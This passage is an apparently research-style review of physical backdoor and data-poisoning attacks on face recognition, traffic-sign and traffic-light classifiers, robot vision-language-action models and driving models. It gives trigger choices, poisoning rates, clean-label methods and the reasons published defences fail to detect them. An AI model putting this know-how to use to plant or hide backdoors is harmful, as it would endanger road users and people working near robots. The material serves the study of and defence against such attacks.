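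The researchers then gave some of the trigger photographs the target person's name and added them to the clean ones. They used three networks that had already learned to recognise faces from large public datasets, replaced the last layer of each and retrained only the last two. They repeated every test with each of the ten volunteers as the target. These are the average attack success rates when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned, with accuracy on clean photographs in brackets:

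| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

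Without a backdoor, the models gave the target's name about 10% of the time, presumably because one volunteer in ten was the target. With a backdoor, six of the seven objects made VGG16 name the target more than 90% of the time, and on the other models only white tape on DenseNet fell short of 90%. Some of these backdoors would still be easy to notice, because accuracy on clean photographs fell from 99% or 100% to about 90% in several cases.

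Wenger and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Their dataset was small, with about 428 clean photographs used for training, so a 25% poisoning rate means roughly 143 poisoned ones.

The researchers also tried a smiley-face sticker on nine kinds of object, such as mugs, laptops and backpacks, which is closer to putting a sticker on a road sign than the face recognition tests were. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time once a tenth of the training pictures were poisoned.

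### Why the earrings failed

The earrings worked poorly as triggers even when the researchers poisoned 40% of the data. At that rate, the attack on VGG16 succeeded 80% of the time, but accuracy on clean photographs fell to 75%. The earrings' small size probably doesn't explain this, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

The researchers used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a model's answer. Even for a model with an earring backdoor, the maps highlighted the face and not the ears. The researchers then edited the photographs to move the triggers and trained new models. Moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised the success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana there lowered it from 98% to 72%.

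The other two networks complicate this finding. On DenseNet, triggers placed off the face still worked 86% to 100% of the time, but accuracy on clean photographs was only 63% to 82%. The researchers think that a model that can't make much use of the trigger learns to link the target's name with ordinary facial features in the poisoned photographs, and then misnames people who have those features. A badly placed trigger can therefore produce a working backdoor that an ordinary accuracy check would expose.

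### Attackers with less control

In the main experiment, the attacker could poison photographs of everyone the model was trained to recognize. Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies data for only some of those people, as a dishonest crowdworker might. They combined photographs of their ten volunteers with a public dataset of 65 celebrities, then poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs, labeling them with the name of a randomly chosen celebrity. The attacker supplied no genuine photographs of that celebrity.

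The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, while the dot stickers worked 85% of the time and the white tape 68%. In a few more tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker needs photographs of people wearing the trigger objects. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana with no one wearing them, pasted them onto clean pictures of faces and trained models on the edited pictures. People wearing the real objects then activated the backdoor about as often as the edited pictures did.

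This result is better than those of Chen and colleagues, and of Doan and colleagues for road signs. The poisoning rates may explain part of the difference, since this test used rates of up to 40%, while Chen and colleagues added at most 200 examples to hundreds of thousands. The objects were also solid rather than faint, and were pasted onto large, mostly front-facing pictures of faces. A small sign seen from a moving car would be a harder test.

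Later research has often used generated images to avoid taking photographs. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) describes getting real triggers into the data as a bottleneck. It uses an image generator to add objects such as a purple bag to pictures of people, then tests the poisoned models on real images as well. *Color Matters* (2026) uses an image-editing model to put black or white masks and sunglasses on celebrities.

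### Blur, video and similar objects

A camera or its software can degrade a picture before the model receives it, so Wenger and colleagues added blur, JPEG compression and random noise, in steps from mild to severe, to the test photographs but not the training photographs. For most triggers, the attack success rate stayed high even when the damage visibly lowered the model's normal accuracy, especially for the sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects. For some of the other triggers, the success rate and accuracy fell together. If a sticker on a distant sign behaved like these, a picture poor enough to stop the sticker from working might also stop the model from reading the sign.

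They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, cropped the faces with software and gave the cropped images to a model with a bandana backdoor. The attack worked on 95% of the images. Cropping helped because it made the face and the bandana fill most of the picture.

Similar objects that other people own can set off an everyday trigger, a problem that printed patterns mostly avoid. The researchers photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and headbands. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. A developer who tested such a model on people in hats would soon notice that something was wrong.

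The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses did so at all. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, and the models had apparently learned from these correctly labelled examples to tell the trigger from similar objects. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Adding correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas also made the bandana backdoor more selective, though some false activations remained.

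Fleets already record many stop signs with stickers and graffiti, and honest annotators label them as stop signs. These pictures would probably make a sticker backdoor more selective too, so fewer ordinary stickers would trigger it by accident. They could also weaken the backdoor if the attacker's sticker looked too much like ordinary ones.

### Four defences

Wenger and colleagues then tried four published defences on models with the six triggers that worked. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the training data for pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. STRIP checks pictures while the model is in use. It blends each one with random clean pictures and flags it if the model's output hardly changes.

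| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: poisoned models detected | Spectral Signatures: poisoned photographs detected | Activation Clustering: poisoned photographs detected | STRIP: trigger photographs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
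| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Even the detection rates above 40% were of little use. When the researchers removed the photographs that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. Activation Clustering flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, so it was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one.

The researchers think these defences fail because they rely on a trigger activating different neurons from a normal picture. A block of bright pixels may do that, but sunglasses and tape resemble things in the clean photographs used to train the network. To test this, they calculated the correlation between neuron activity for trigger photographs and for clean ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the last fully connected layer, it ranged from 0.33 for sunglasses to 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo.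 They give no such figures for a digital trigger, so the comparison is incomplete. STRIP failed for the simpler reason that it blends two pictures, which makes real objects hard to see.

The high poisoning rate may also have contributed. The training set had about 43 clean photographs of each volunteer and about 143 poisoned ones labeled with the target's name. Methods that search for outliers usually assume that poisoned examples are a minority, but here they made up about three quarters of the photographs with the target's label. The same methods might do better against a fleet attack, in which poisoned recordings would be a tiny share of the data. But a person looking through the photographs labeled as the target here would see at once that most showed other people.

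Some later defences look specifically for wearable triggers. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method whose top five guesses included the right accessory 74% of the time.

### Triggers already present in public photographs

The face photographs took months to collect. To avoid that work, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for ready-made triggers. They describe the search in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the conference version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*.

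They treated each collection as a network of objects, with a link between two objects that appear in the same picture at least 15 times. A good trigger appears often and alongside many other things, so they looked for objects near the centre of this network. One of their measures, betweenness centrality, is

c(v) = Σ σⱼₖ(v) / σⱼₖ

where σⱼₖ is the number of shortest routes between objects j and k, and σⱼₖ(v) is how many of those routes pass through object v. The sum runs over all pairs of other objects.

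For each candidate trigger, the researchers then chose a group of objects that often appear with it but rarely with each other, because otherwise the model might link the attacker's label to the wrong object. They required at least 200 pictures of each object without the trigger and 50 with it. They excluded people and body parts as triggers because these appear in too many pictures by accident.

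In Open Images, "wheel" was one of the best candidates, as it could act as a trigger for ten classes, including ambulances, limousines, trains and licence plates. Jeans could be a trigger for classes such as guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. The researchers then relabelled the selected pictures that contained the trigger, without editing the images themselves.

These are the average results with 20% of the training pictures poisoned:

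| Collection | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with a backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 70% | 58% |

The smiley sticker had a success rate of 84% at the same poisoning rate. This gap is unsurprising, since the sticker always looked the same, while wheels and jeans vary widely. The loss of 7 to 11 percentage points in clean accuracy would also be hard to hide.

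The four defences did badly here too. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of models, Activation Clustering found 10% of the poisoned pictures and STRIP found 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4% on average. A fifth defence, SentiNet, looks for trigger objects by mapping the image regions that most affect the model's answer. It found 57%, but results varied widely between datasets.

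Street recordings must contain many such combinations, like bicycles next to bins or cones next to vans. Someone who controls the labels could therefore use an object already on the road instead of placing one. An environment-only attacker could not do this, because it requires wrong labels.

### From faces to roads

The face experiments make it more plausible that an ordinary object could act as a trigger on a road. The volunteers wore shop-bought items in varied light and surroundings, and the networks learned these as triggers even though they had no special pattern. Placement would probably matter on a road too. A sign-recognition model presumably relies mostly on the front of the sign, so a sticker beside the lettering should work better than one on the pole.

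The poisoning rates are much harder to transfer to fleet data. To reach a rate of 25% in *HelloWorld*'s fleet dataset, an attacker would need about 166,000 poisoned clips in addition to the clips the team kept. Chen and colleagues showed that a far smaller share can be enough, but their most consistent results came from edited pictures.

Retraining only the last layers is another difference, although its effect is unclear. A driving developer may train much more of the network, which gives it more freedom to learn a new trigger, but may also use far more normal data. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches with real glasses, training one network from scratch and only the last layer of another, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

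The assigned labels matter most. In all of these attacks, the researchers put the target's name on photographs of other people, which an honest annotator who knew the faces would not do. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding unedited, correctly labeled photographs of the target wearing sunglasses gave an attack success rate of 0% for four of the five pairs of people tested.

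## Attacks that work although every label is correct

The sunglasses did work for the fifth pair. Dao and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses until they equalled 10% of the target's photographs. The model then gave the target's name to 81.5% of photographs of the other person in sunglasses. This probably happened because the target already wore black glasses in most of the ordinary photographs, so the model had learned to treat something dark around the eyes as a sign of that person.

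### How an object becomes evidence

A model can use anything in the picture that helps it predict the label. If an object often appears with one class and rarely with others, the model tends to learn to use the object as evidence for that class. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they call the link between the object and the class a spurious correlation. It usually happens by accident, but an attacker could cause it on purpose by placing an object beside one class while the fleet records, then exploit it by showing the object with another class.

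In the sticker plan, the attacker would again put the stickers on speed limit signs, so that the correct label is the one the attacker wants. The new difficulty is that every picture also contains a real speed limit sign, so the model can predict the label without learning to use the sticker.

The attack is more likely to work when the sign is hard to see. Suppose the shape and colour of a clear stop sign make "stop" 99 times as likely as "speed limit", while the sticker makes "speed limit" 20 times as likely as "stop". If the model treats these as independent clues, the odds are 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1, in favour of "stop", and the attack fails. If fog or distance reduces the evidence from shape and colour to 4 to 1, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of "speed limit".

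The sticker's weight also grows slowly when the real sign is easy to recognise. In a simple two-class model, one training picture changes the weight w on the sticker in proportion to

−∂ℓ/∂w = (1 − p)x

where x is 1 if the sticker is visible and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct label. If the sign alone brings p to 0.99, the picture pushes the weight up by 0.01 units. If the sign is so unclear that p is 0.5, the push is 50 times as large. Large networks are more complicated, but the same factor of 1 − p appears in their usual loss function.

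*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out that backdoor poisoning and spurious correlations are very similar, but researchers mostly study them separately. This may be one reason so few experiments test shortcuts as an attack.

### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel and colleagues ran the published experiment that comes closest to an environment-only attack on a driving fleet. In their scenario, a company trains a traffic light classifier in one town and retrains it on recordings from another, where the lights may look different. People in the second town honestly label each light as red, yellow or green.

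The attacker installs electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights, or buys advertising space on existing ones, and changes the picture whenever the light changes. While the cars record, the billboards show the "bait", which is a dog with green, a cat with red and a fish with yellow. After the company deploys the retrained model, the attacker makes the "switch" by showing each picture with a different colour. The attacker does not alter the lights, the recordings or the labels.

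The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They collected 10,400 images of each traffic-light colour in the first town, which had 24 lights, and 12,400 of each in the second, which had 37. The simulated car saved images only within 35 m of a light. The classifier was ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, adapted to choose between the three colours.

The classifier was right 99.57% of the time in the first town but only 65.51% of the time in the second. Retraining on unpoisoned local recordings raised this to 98.25%. The test images for that last figure included billboards, so billboards alone did not confuse an honestly trained model. These are the accuracies after retraining on recordings with matching billboards and then swapping the pictures:

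| Lights with billboards during recording | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy with billboards at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at different lights | Accuracy at all lights with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | – | 35% |

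With nine affected lights, the model did slightly worse at those lights than it had across the town before retraining. It also used the shortcut at junctions that had no billboard during recording, so it had not simply memorised a few places. Different pictures worked about as well, and in one such test, with 18 affected lights, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%.

Even with a billboard at every light, the model apparently used both the pictures and the traffic lights. It was still right about a third of the time after the switch, when relying on the pictures alone would have made it wrong every time. This may be because it had already learned to recognize traffic lights in the first town.

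Companies often retrain only the last layers of a network. Patel and colleagues tested this with 18 affected lights and found that it weakened the attack but did not stop it. Accuracy at the affected lights was 73.7% when they retrained 21% of the parameters, 65.7% when they retrained 42%, and 62.4% when they retrained all of them.

The results omit how often the model mistook red for green, which matters for safety. In the researchers' description of the attack, the dog, the picture for green, appears at a red light. But in the test set they describe, the dog appears at yellow, the fish at red and the cat at green, so a model that followed the pictures would read red as yellow, yellow as green and green as red. These mistakes could still cause a crash, but the overall accuracy does not show how often a car would drive through a red light.

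The other is how well the poisoned model reads lights without billboards, since a backdoor should stay hidden there. It probably reads them well, because in all but one of the tests most of the lights had no billboard. A developer who checked the model on other recordings from the same weeks would probably notice nothing, because the billboards in those recordings would still match the lights and the shortcut would help the model answer correctly.

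### Would the billboards work on a large fleet?

The most serious limitation is that the retraining used data from only one small town. The three lights with billboards were 8% of that town's lights, but they would be only 0.03% of a dataset covering 10,000 lights. The other lights have no billboards, so they would not contradict the ones that do, but they would teach the model to read traffic lights well without help. That would make 1 − p small and leave little for the billboards to add. The attack is more plausible against a company that adapts a model to each new city using mostly local recordings.

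The dataset was also small and probably repetitive. The simulator recorded 60 frames a second, so the 37,200 images cover just over ten minutes of video. Removing near-duplicates, as many developers do, would leave far fewer images.

The simple classifier is another serious limit, at least for some fleets. The billboard can influence the answer only if it is in the image the model receives. Some systems first find the traffic light and then classify a small crop around it, which would leave out most billboards. A model that takes in the whole scene lacks this protection. A real car may also compare its reading of the light with a map, earlier frames or the movement of other traffic.

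Controlling the displays would be difficult and risky for the attacker. An ordinary poster beside a traffic light would not work, because cars would record it with all three colours and its presence would not indicate which one was lit. The attacker needs screens that change with the lights at several junctions, and renting or installing them would leave evidence. Attacks on traffic signs avoid this problem, because a speed limit sign always belongs to the same class and a fixed object beside it always appears with that class.

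The simulator's lack of variety matters more than any difference in visibility. With the example camera used earlier, a 3 m billboard would be about 140 pixels wide at 35 m, so a real camera would record it clearly. But real streets have more glare, traffic, clutter and unrelated advertisements than a simulated town, all of which could make the pictures a less reliable clue.

Nobody appears to have published a replication with real cars or in a larger simulated city. The closest later work is *Mirage*, in which the attacker puts an object on some cars so that data-collection vehicles record it with their laser sensors. Annotators correctly label the cars as cars. The attacker later puts the object on a pedestrian or cyclist, hoping the detector will report a car.

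The researchers designed a cluster of laser points on a computer and added it to 16 of the 3,260 recordings (0.5%) in the public KITTI dataset, without placing any physical objects. When they then added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, one detector reported a car in 73% of cases, compared with 42% for a detector poisoned with a random ball of points.

Both types of ball made the detector miss the pedestrian or cyclist almost every time, but the main comparison does not include an unpoisoned detector, so some of this effect may come from adding a dense ball of points to a person rather than from the poisoning. The ball had a radius of 1 m, and the attack was much weaker at 0.9 m or less. An object 2 m wide would be hard to attach to a pedestrian unnoticed. The researchers say it is an open question whether a physical attack is practical.

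### Narcissus needs very few images but edits them

Other clean-label attacks make the trigger itself easier to learn. In *Narcissus*, the attacker has examples of the target class and some public pictures of other things, but no access to the developer's model. The attacker trains a substitute model f on these pictures and searches for a pattern δ that makes the target class even easier to recognise:

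minimise over δ:  Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t)

The sum runs over pictures x of the target class t. In most tests, δ could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The result is a faint pattern that a network strongly associates with the class. The attacker adds it to a few correctly labelled pictures of the class, then adds a version three times as strong to the pictures they want the trained model to misclassify.

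Altering 25 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 (0.05%) gave an attack success rate of 97.4%. Altering three of the 12,454 pictures in a dataset of celebrity faces gave 99.9%, and altering 50 of the 100,000 in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, gave 85.8%.

In the same tests, ordinary triggers did badly with correct labels. With the same numbers of pictures, a BadNets trigger worked 2.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% when the labels were wrong, and almost never on the other two datasets. To exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, ordinary triggers had to appear in about 70% of the target class. At that point, accuracy on clean pictures of the class had fallen from 94% to about 85%, which a developer could notice. For the sticker plan, this would mean putting stickers on more than two thirds of the speed limit signs in the training data.

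The researchers call Narcissus the first clean-label attack to work robustly in the physical world. For that test, they reduced the pattern to a square 8 pixels wide in pictures 64 pixels wide and designed it to work at different positions, angles and colours. They pasted it into 50 image files of bullfrogs. After training, they displayed the square on an iPhone 13 screen in front of a camera. They report that the model then output "bullfrog", while models poisoned with a white square or random noise did not react this way to their own triggers.

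The only evidence is a video and screenshots from it, with no success rate or measured distance. The physical part began only after training, so a bystander could not carry out the attack as published. Someone could in principle print such a square and attach it to real objects, because the pattern does not depend on the picture underneath. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a network would still learn the pattern after printing, recording and image processing.

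Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, achieve similar results without training a substitute model. They calculate which faint pattern should stand out most from ordinary pictures, and arrive at a checkerboard of alternately lighter and darker pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so this alternation is rare. Adding it to 20 pictures in CIFAR-10 (0.04%) gave an attack success rate of 95.7%. A real object could hardly produce this pattern, because the squares would have to line up exactly with the pixels of the model's input. Even slight blur or resizing would average them into grey.

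### Real sunglasses, but digital poisoning

Dao and colleagues wanted an ordinary object as the trigger, so they could not choose a pattern that networks learn easily. They hid information about the object in pictures that do not contain it. In their most reliable method, the attacker first calculates how mislabelled photographs of the source person in sunglasses would change a model during training. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of correctly labelled photographs of the target until these change the model in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

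1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

where g₁ is the gradient, or direction of change, from the altered photographs and g₂ is the gradient from the mislabelled ones. The result is 0 when the two directions are identical. When the researchers amplified the changes to the pixels, the outline of the sunglasses was often visible.

In the 2024 experiments, the attacker altered 10% of the target's photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. Real sunglasses then worked as a trigger 98% to 100% of the time for all five pairs. With a limit of 8 levels, the results ranged from 0% to 98%. In a separate test on animals, which used photographs of a cat with a tennis ball, the ball worked only 10% to 36% of the time, even with the 16-level limit.

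The version presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, improved the method and compared it with simpler attacks. The attacker altered 26 to 30 photographs, or 0.23% to 0.29% of the training data. These are the success rates when the developer retrained the whole network:

| Trigger | Plain object, correct labels | Altered pixels, correct labels | Real photographs of the object, wrong labels |
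|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 0.1% | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Phone | 0.0% | 61.5% | 56.4% |

The plain-object column is the relevant one for an attacker who can change only the environment. For the faces, the researchers added correctly labelled photographs of the target wearing the object. They had no such photographs for the animals, so they pasted the ball or phone into existing pictures. At these low poisoning rates, none of the four objects became a shortcut strong enough to override the real features.

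The successful attack needs much more access. The attacker can read and edit the training files, has photographs of the source person or animal with the trigger, and knows which type of network the developer uses. When the attacker prepared the pictures on a different type of network, the success rate was at most 2.4%. Preparing them on four types together solved this problem for three of them and raised the rate to 37% for the fourth. No object in front of a camera could make these pixel changes, which differ from one picture to the next.

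### When a plain object could be enough

The exception among the five pairs shows that an ordinary object is easier to learn as a trigger when the model already sometimes mistakes the source person wearing it for the target. Before the researchers added any photographs of the target in sunglasses, one model made this mistake on 26% of the source person's sunglasses photographs. In a single follow-up test, adding 12 photographs raised this to 75%, but repeated runs with the same share of added photographs averaged only 35%.

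To check this explanation, Dao and colleagues took a training set with 23 added photographs and removed the 34 pictures of the target that were most similar, in the network's representation, to the source person in sunglasses. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6%, whereas it was 70% when they removed 34 of the target's pictures at random. The shortcut therefore depended on a small group of similar pictures, not on the size of the dataset.

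Correct labels made these attacks unreliable but did not always prevent them, and success also depended on the network. In a test of six pairs on VGG16, plain photographs with correct labels worked 99%, 64% and 42% of the time for three pairs, and at most 4% of the time for the others. On Inception-ResNet, only one of the same pairs exceeded 6%.

The object is much more useful to an attacker if it hides the features the model would otherwise use to answer correctly. An unpoisoned model recognised one volunteer mainly by the area around the eyes and another mainly by the right cheek. When they wore sunglasses, the model's average loss was 0.69 for the first and 0.004 for the second, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 99.6% for the correct name. Dao and colleagues found that the first volunteer was also easier to pass off as someone else, although they measured this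 with altered pixels. A small sticker on a stop sign leaves the shape, colour and lettering visible, so it is more like the sunglasses on the second volunteer.

Training pictures that show the sticker on other kinds of sign weaken the shortcut. Suppose the real sign is unreadable and the model can use only the sticker. If it was trained on pictures of the sticker on 200 speed limit signs and 10 stop signs, it will favour "speed limit" by about 20 to 1. With 100 stop signs, the odds fall to 2 to 1. An attacker can avoid such pictures by choosing an unusual sticker, although similar-looking ordinary stickers on other signs could still weaken the shortcut.

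These conditions help explain why the billboards worked with 8% of the lights while ordinary triggers on CIFAR-10 needed 70% of a class. The billboards matched the colours perfectly, with no counterexamples in the recordings. The model also started at only 65.51% accuracy in the new town, so it had trouble using the lights themselves at first. However, the experiments measure success differently, and the billboard results count any wrong colour as an error.

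A fleet could meet some of these conditions unintentionally, because developers search for scenes that their models handle badly, and in those scenes the features that identify an object are often hard to see. A rare type of sign is also more exposed than a common one, because a few placed objects would appear in a larger share of its pictures. An ordinary stop sign is one of the easiest objects on the road to recognize, and a sticker would have to outweigh the features that make it so. If the sticker had any effect, it would most likely make the model misread signs that were already distant, dirty or partly hidden.

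## Robots and driving models that learn from recorded behaviour

Many robot and driving models learn to copy what the driver or operator did next in a recording. That behaviour serves as the label, although it is not the single right answer in the way that "stop sign" is for a picture of one. Anyone who can influence the behaviour can therefore influence what the model learns.

### What a model learns from a recorded action

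In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train such a model, each example pairs what the machine observed with the action a person took. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, θ)

where oₜ is the observation at moment t, aₜ is the recorded action and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its oₜ contains the images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and usually the positions of the robot's joints. In a model that predicts video, the next frames take the place of aₜ.

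Recorded actions are harder to check than labels. A reviewer can see that the label "speed limit" is wrong for a stop sign, but can't easily tell whether a driver who slowed down beside a parked van had a good reason.

A minority of recordings can also have more influence than a minority of wrong labels. Suppose an unusual object appears in 100 otherwise similar recordings, and the drivers brake hard in 30 of them and drive on in 70. A model that picks the most likely action will drive on. So will a model that minimises the absolute error, because it learns the median. But a model that minimises the squared error learns the average and brakes at about 30% of full strength. Other models, including the robot model π₀, generate an action from random noise, and a well-trained one would brake hard about 30% of the time. These results are derived from the loss functions, not measured, and they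 assume that nothing else in the images explains why some drivers braked.

### Objects that redirect a robot arm

In most experiments on VLAs, the attacker replaces the recorded movements rather than influencing the operator's behaviour. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares existing attacks and adds a new one, BackdoorVLA, in which the attacker puts an object into the images, adds the word "magic" to the instruction and swaps the recorded movements for those of a different task. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, three models carried out the attacker's task in an average of 58.4% of simulated trials. On a real arm the average was 50%, though without the trigger the arm completed its normal task only 60% of the time.

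In simulation, the trigger word alone worked 67% of the time on average, and the trigger object alone worked 46% of the time. The object's results varied widely. On OpenVLA, one of the three models, it worked 99% of the time in one set of tasks and 5% in another, where the word worked every time. The object's results are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only change the robot's surroundings, because that attacker can place an object but usually can't choose the instruction.

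Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, had much more success with fewer poisoned demonstrations. Their attack aims to make the robot ignore its instruction and put the trigger object on a plate whenever that object is on the table. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, this worked 78.2% of the time on average across four VLAs and four sets of simulated tasks. In the same tests, BackdoorVLA averaged 15.5%, and GoBA, another 2025 attack triggered by a physical object, averaged about 13%.

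The earlier attacks could do more harm than those low figures suggest. GoBA made the robots fail their original task about 80% of the time when the trigger was present. In the cases that Huang and colleagues examined step by step, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed to put it down properly. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the work would not need the robot to complete that last step.

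The new attack's higher success rate depends on access to the model and its training. The attacker uses the model to adjust the object's appearance, size and position, then trains the model in a way that keeps the many normal demonstrations from outweighing the few poisoned ones. In one set of tests, the full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the adjusted object with ordinary training and 20.4% for the unadjusted object with the special training. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the object to the model, which someone without the model could not do in this way.

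For the physical test, the researchers trained one model on four tasks, each with 200 normal demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With a blue cup on the table, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it still failed its assigned task in 32 of 80 trials.

### Visible triggers are less reliable on real robots

Both attacks worked less often on a real arm than in simulation. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that visible triggers are fragile because light, viewpoint and background change, so they use the arm's starting pose as the trigger. The attacker, who could be a dishonest maintenance technician, edits 10% of the training data to pair an unusual starting pose with reversed movements, and later sets the arm to that pose before a task.

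The team tested five models on five tasks with a low-cost arm. The starting pose made the arm fail about 90% to 98% of the time, while two earlier attacks with visible triggers succeeded 36% to 76% of the time. In simulation the three attacks did about equally well, which supports the argument that real conditions weaken visible triggers. The visible triggers still had a clear effect. In the weakest result, from a task of pushing a tennis ball, the failure rate rose from 13% without the trigger to 36% with it.

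Guo and colleagues add that many robot arms work in factories and warehouses closed to the public, where an outsider would need help even to place an object.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes triggers that hardly anyone would notice, such as an open drawer, an upturned cup or a person in a plaid shirt. For a trigger like the open drawer, the attacker picks existing recordings in which the drawer is open, without editing any images. A visitor could easily open a drawer in front of a robot, but the attacker in this work also replaces the recorded movements, changes the training software and publishes the finished model.

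### Three recordings that stopped a robot arm

A very small number of poisoned recordings can be enough when the attacker controls everything in them. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained smolVLA, a small open model, on 320 recordings of an arm placing a Lego brick on a black square. They then added poisoned recordings with the made-up command "!Imperio" in the instruction. In these recordings, they replaced every video frame with the first one and every action with one fixed joint position.

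After training with three poisoned recordings, the arm failed in all 90 trials with the trigger word in the instruction, moving to a fixed pose instead of reaching for the brick. The word worked at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, although in training it had appeared only at the beginning. Without the word, the arm succeeded about half the time, the same as an unpoisoned arm, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

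With a single poisoned recording, the success rate with the trigger word was 6.7%. The word also reduced an unpoisoned model's success rate to 27.8%, presumably because the word was new to it, so not all of the drop can be attributed to the poisoning.

Three recordings also contain many more than three training examples, because each lasted 15 seconds and paired the same word with the same action throughout. A developer who thins out near-identical frames would remove most of a recording in which nothing moves.

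The experiment covered one task, one trigger word and one type of robot. The attacker would realistically be someone who contributes to a shared dataset, such as those on the open robotics platform LeRobot. The attack doesn't require an object in front of a camera.

### Balloons, passing cars and a vanishing rider

Researchers have planted backdoors in driving models that produce written advice, steering commands and predicted video. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, studied models that take in a road scene and recommend an action in words. In their study, the attacker supplies the finished model. To train it, the attacker uses an image editor to add an everyday object to 3,000 road images and changes the advice to "accelerate suddenly" or "brake suddenly".

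The researchers then tested one of the models on real photographs. It recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of 100 photographs of people holding a red balloon. A version whose target action was sudden braking recommended it in 70%. A football triggered the target action in 92% of 25 photographs, whether that action was acceleration or braking. The results for a traffic cone, 65% and 70%, are harder to trust because neither percentage is possible with the 25 photographs the paper reports. No car acted on the recommendations in this test.

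In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) use the movements of other cars as the trigger. In one version, two cars overtake the target car at the same moment. The attacker works for an annotation company and poisons the dataset with drives in which the target car suddenly turns left or brakes. Most of the models in this study learn from rewards, which are scores for how good each action was, so the attacker changes the rewards too. The experiments used a simulator that gives the models data such as speed and the distance to nearby objects, not camera images.

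With 10% of the data poisoned and two cars overtaking together as the trigger, the most capable model never reached its destination in 100 test drives at each of three difficulty levels. More complicated manoeuvres worked less well as triggers. Behavioural cloning was also harder to attack, at least on the most difficult roads, where the poisoned model failed on 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it.

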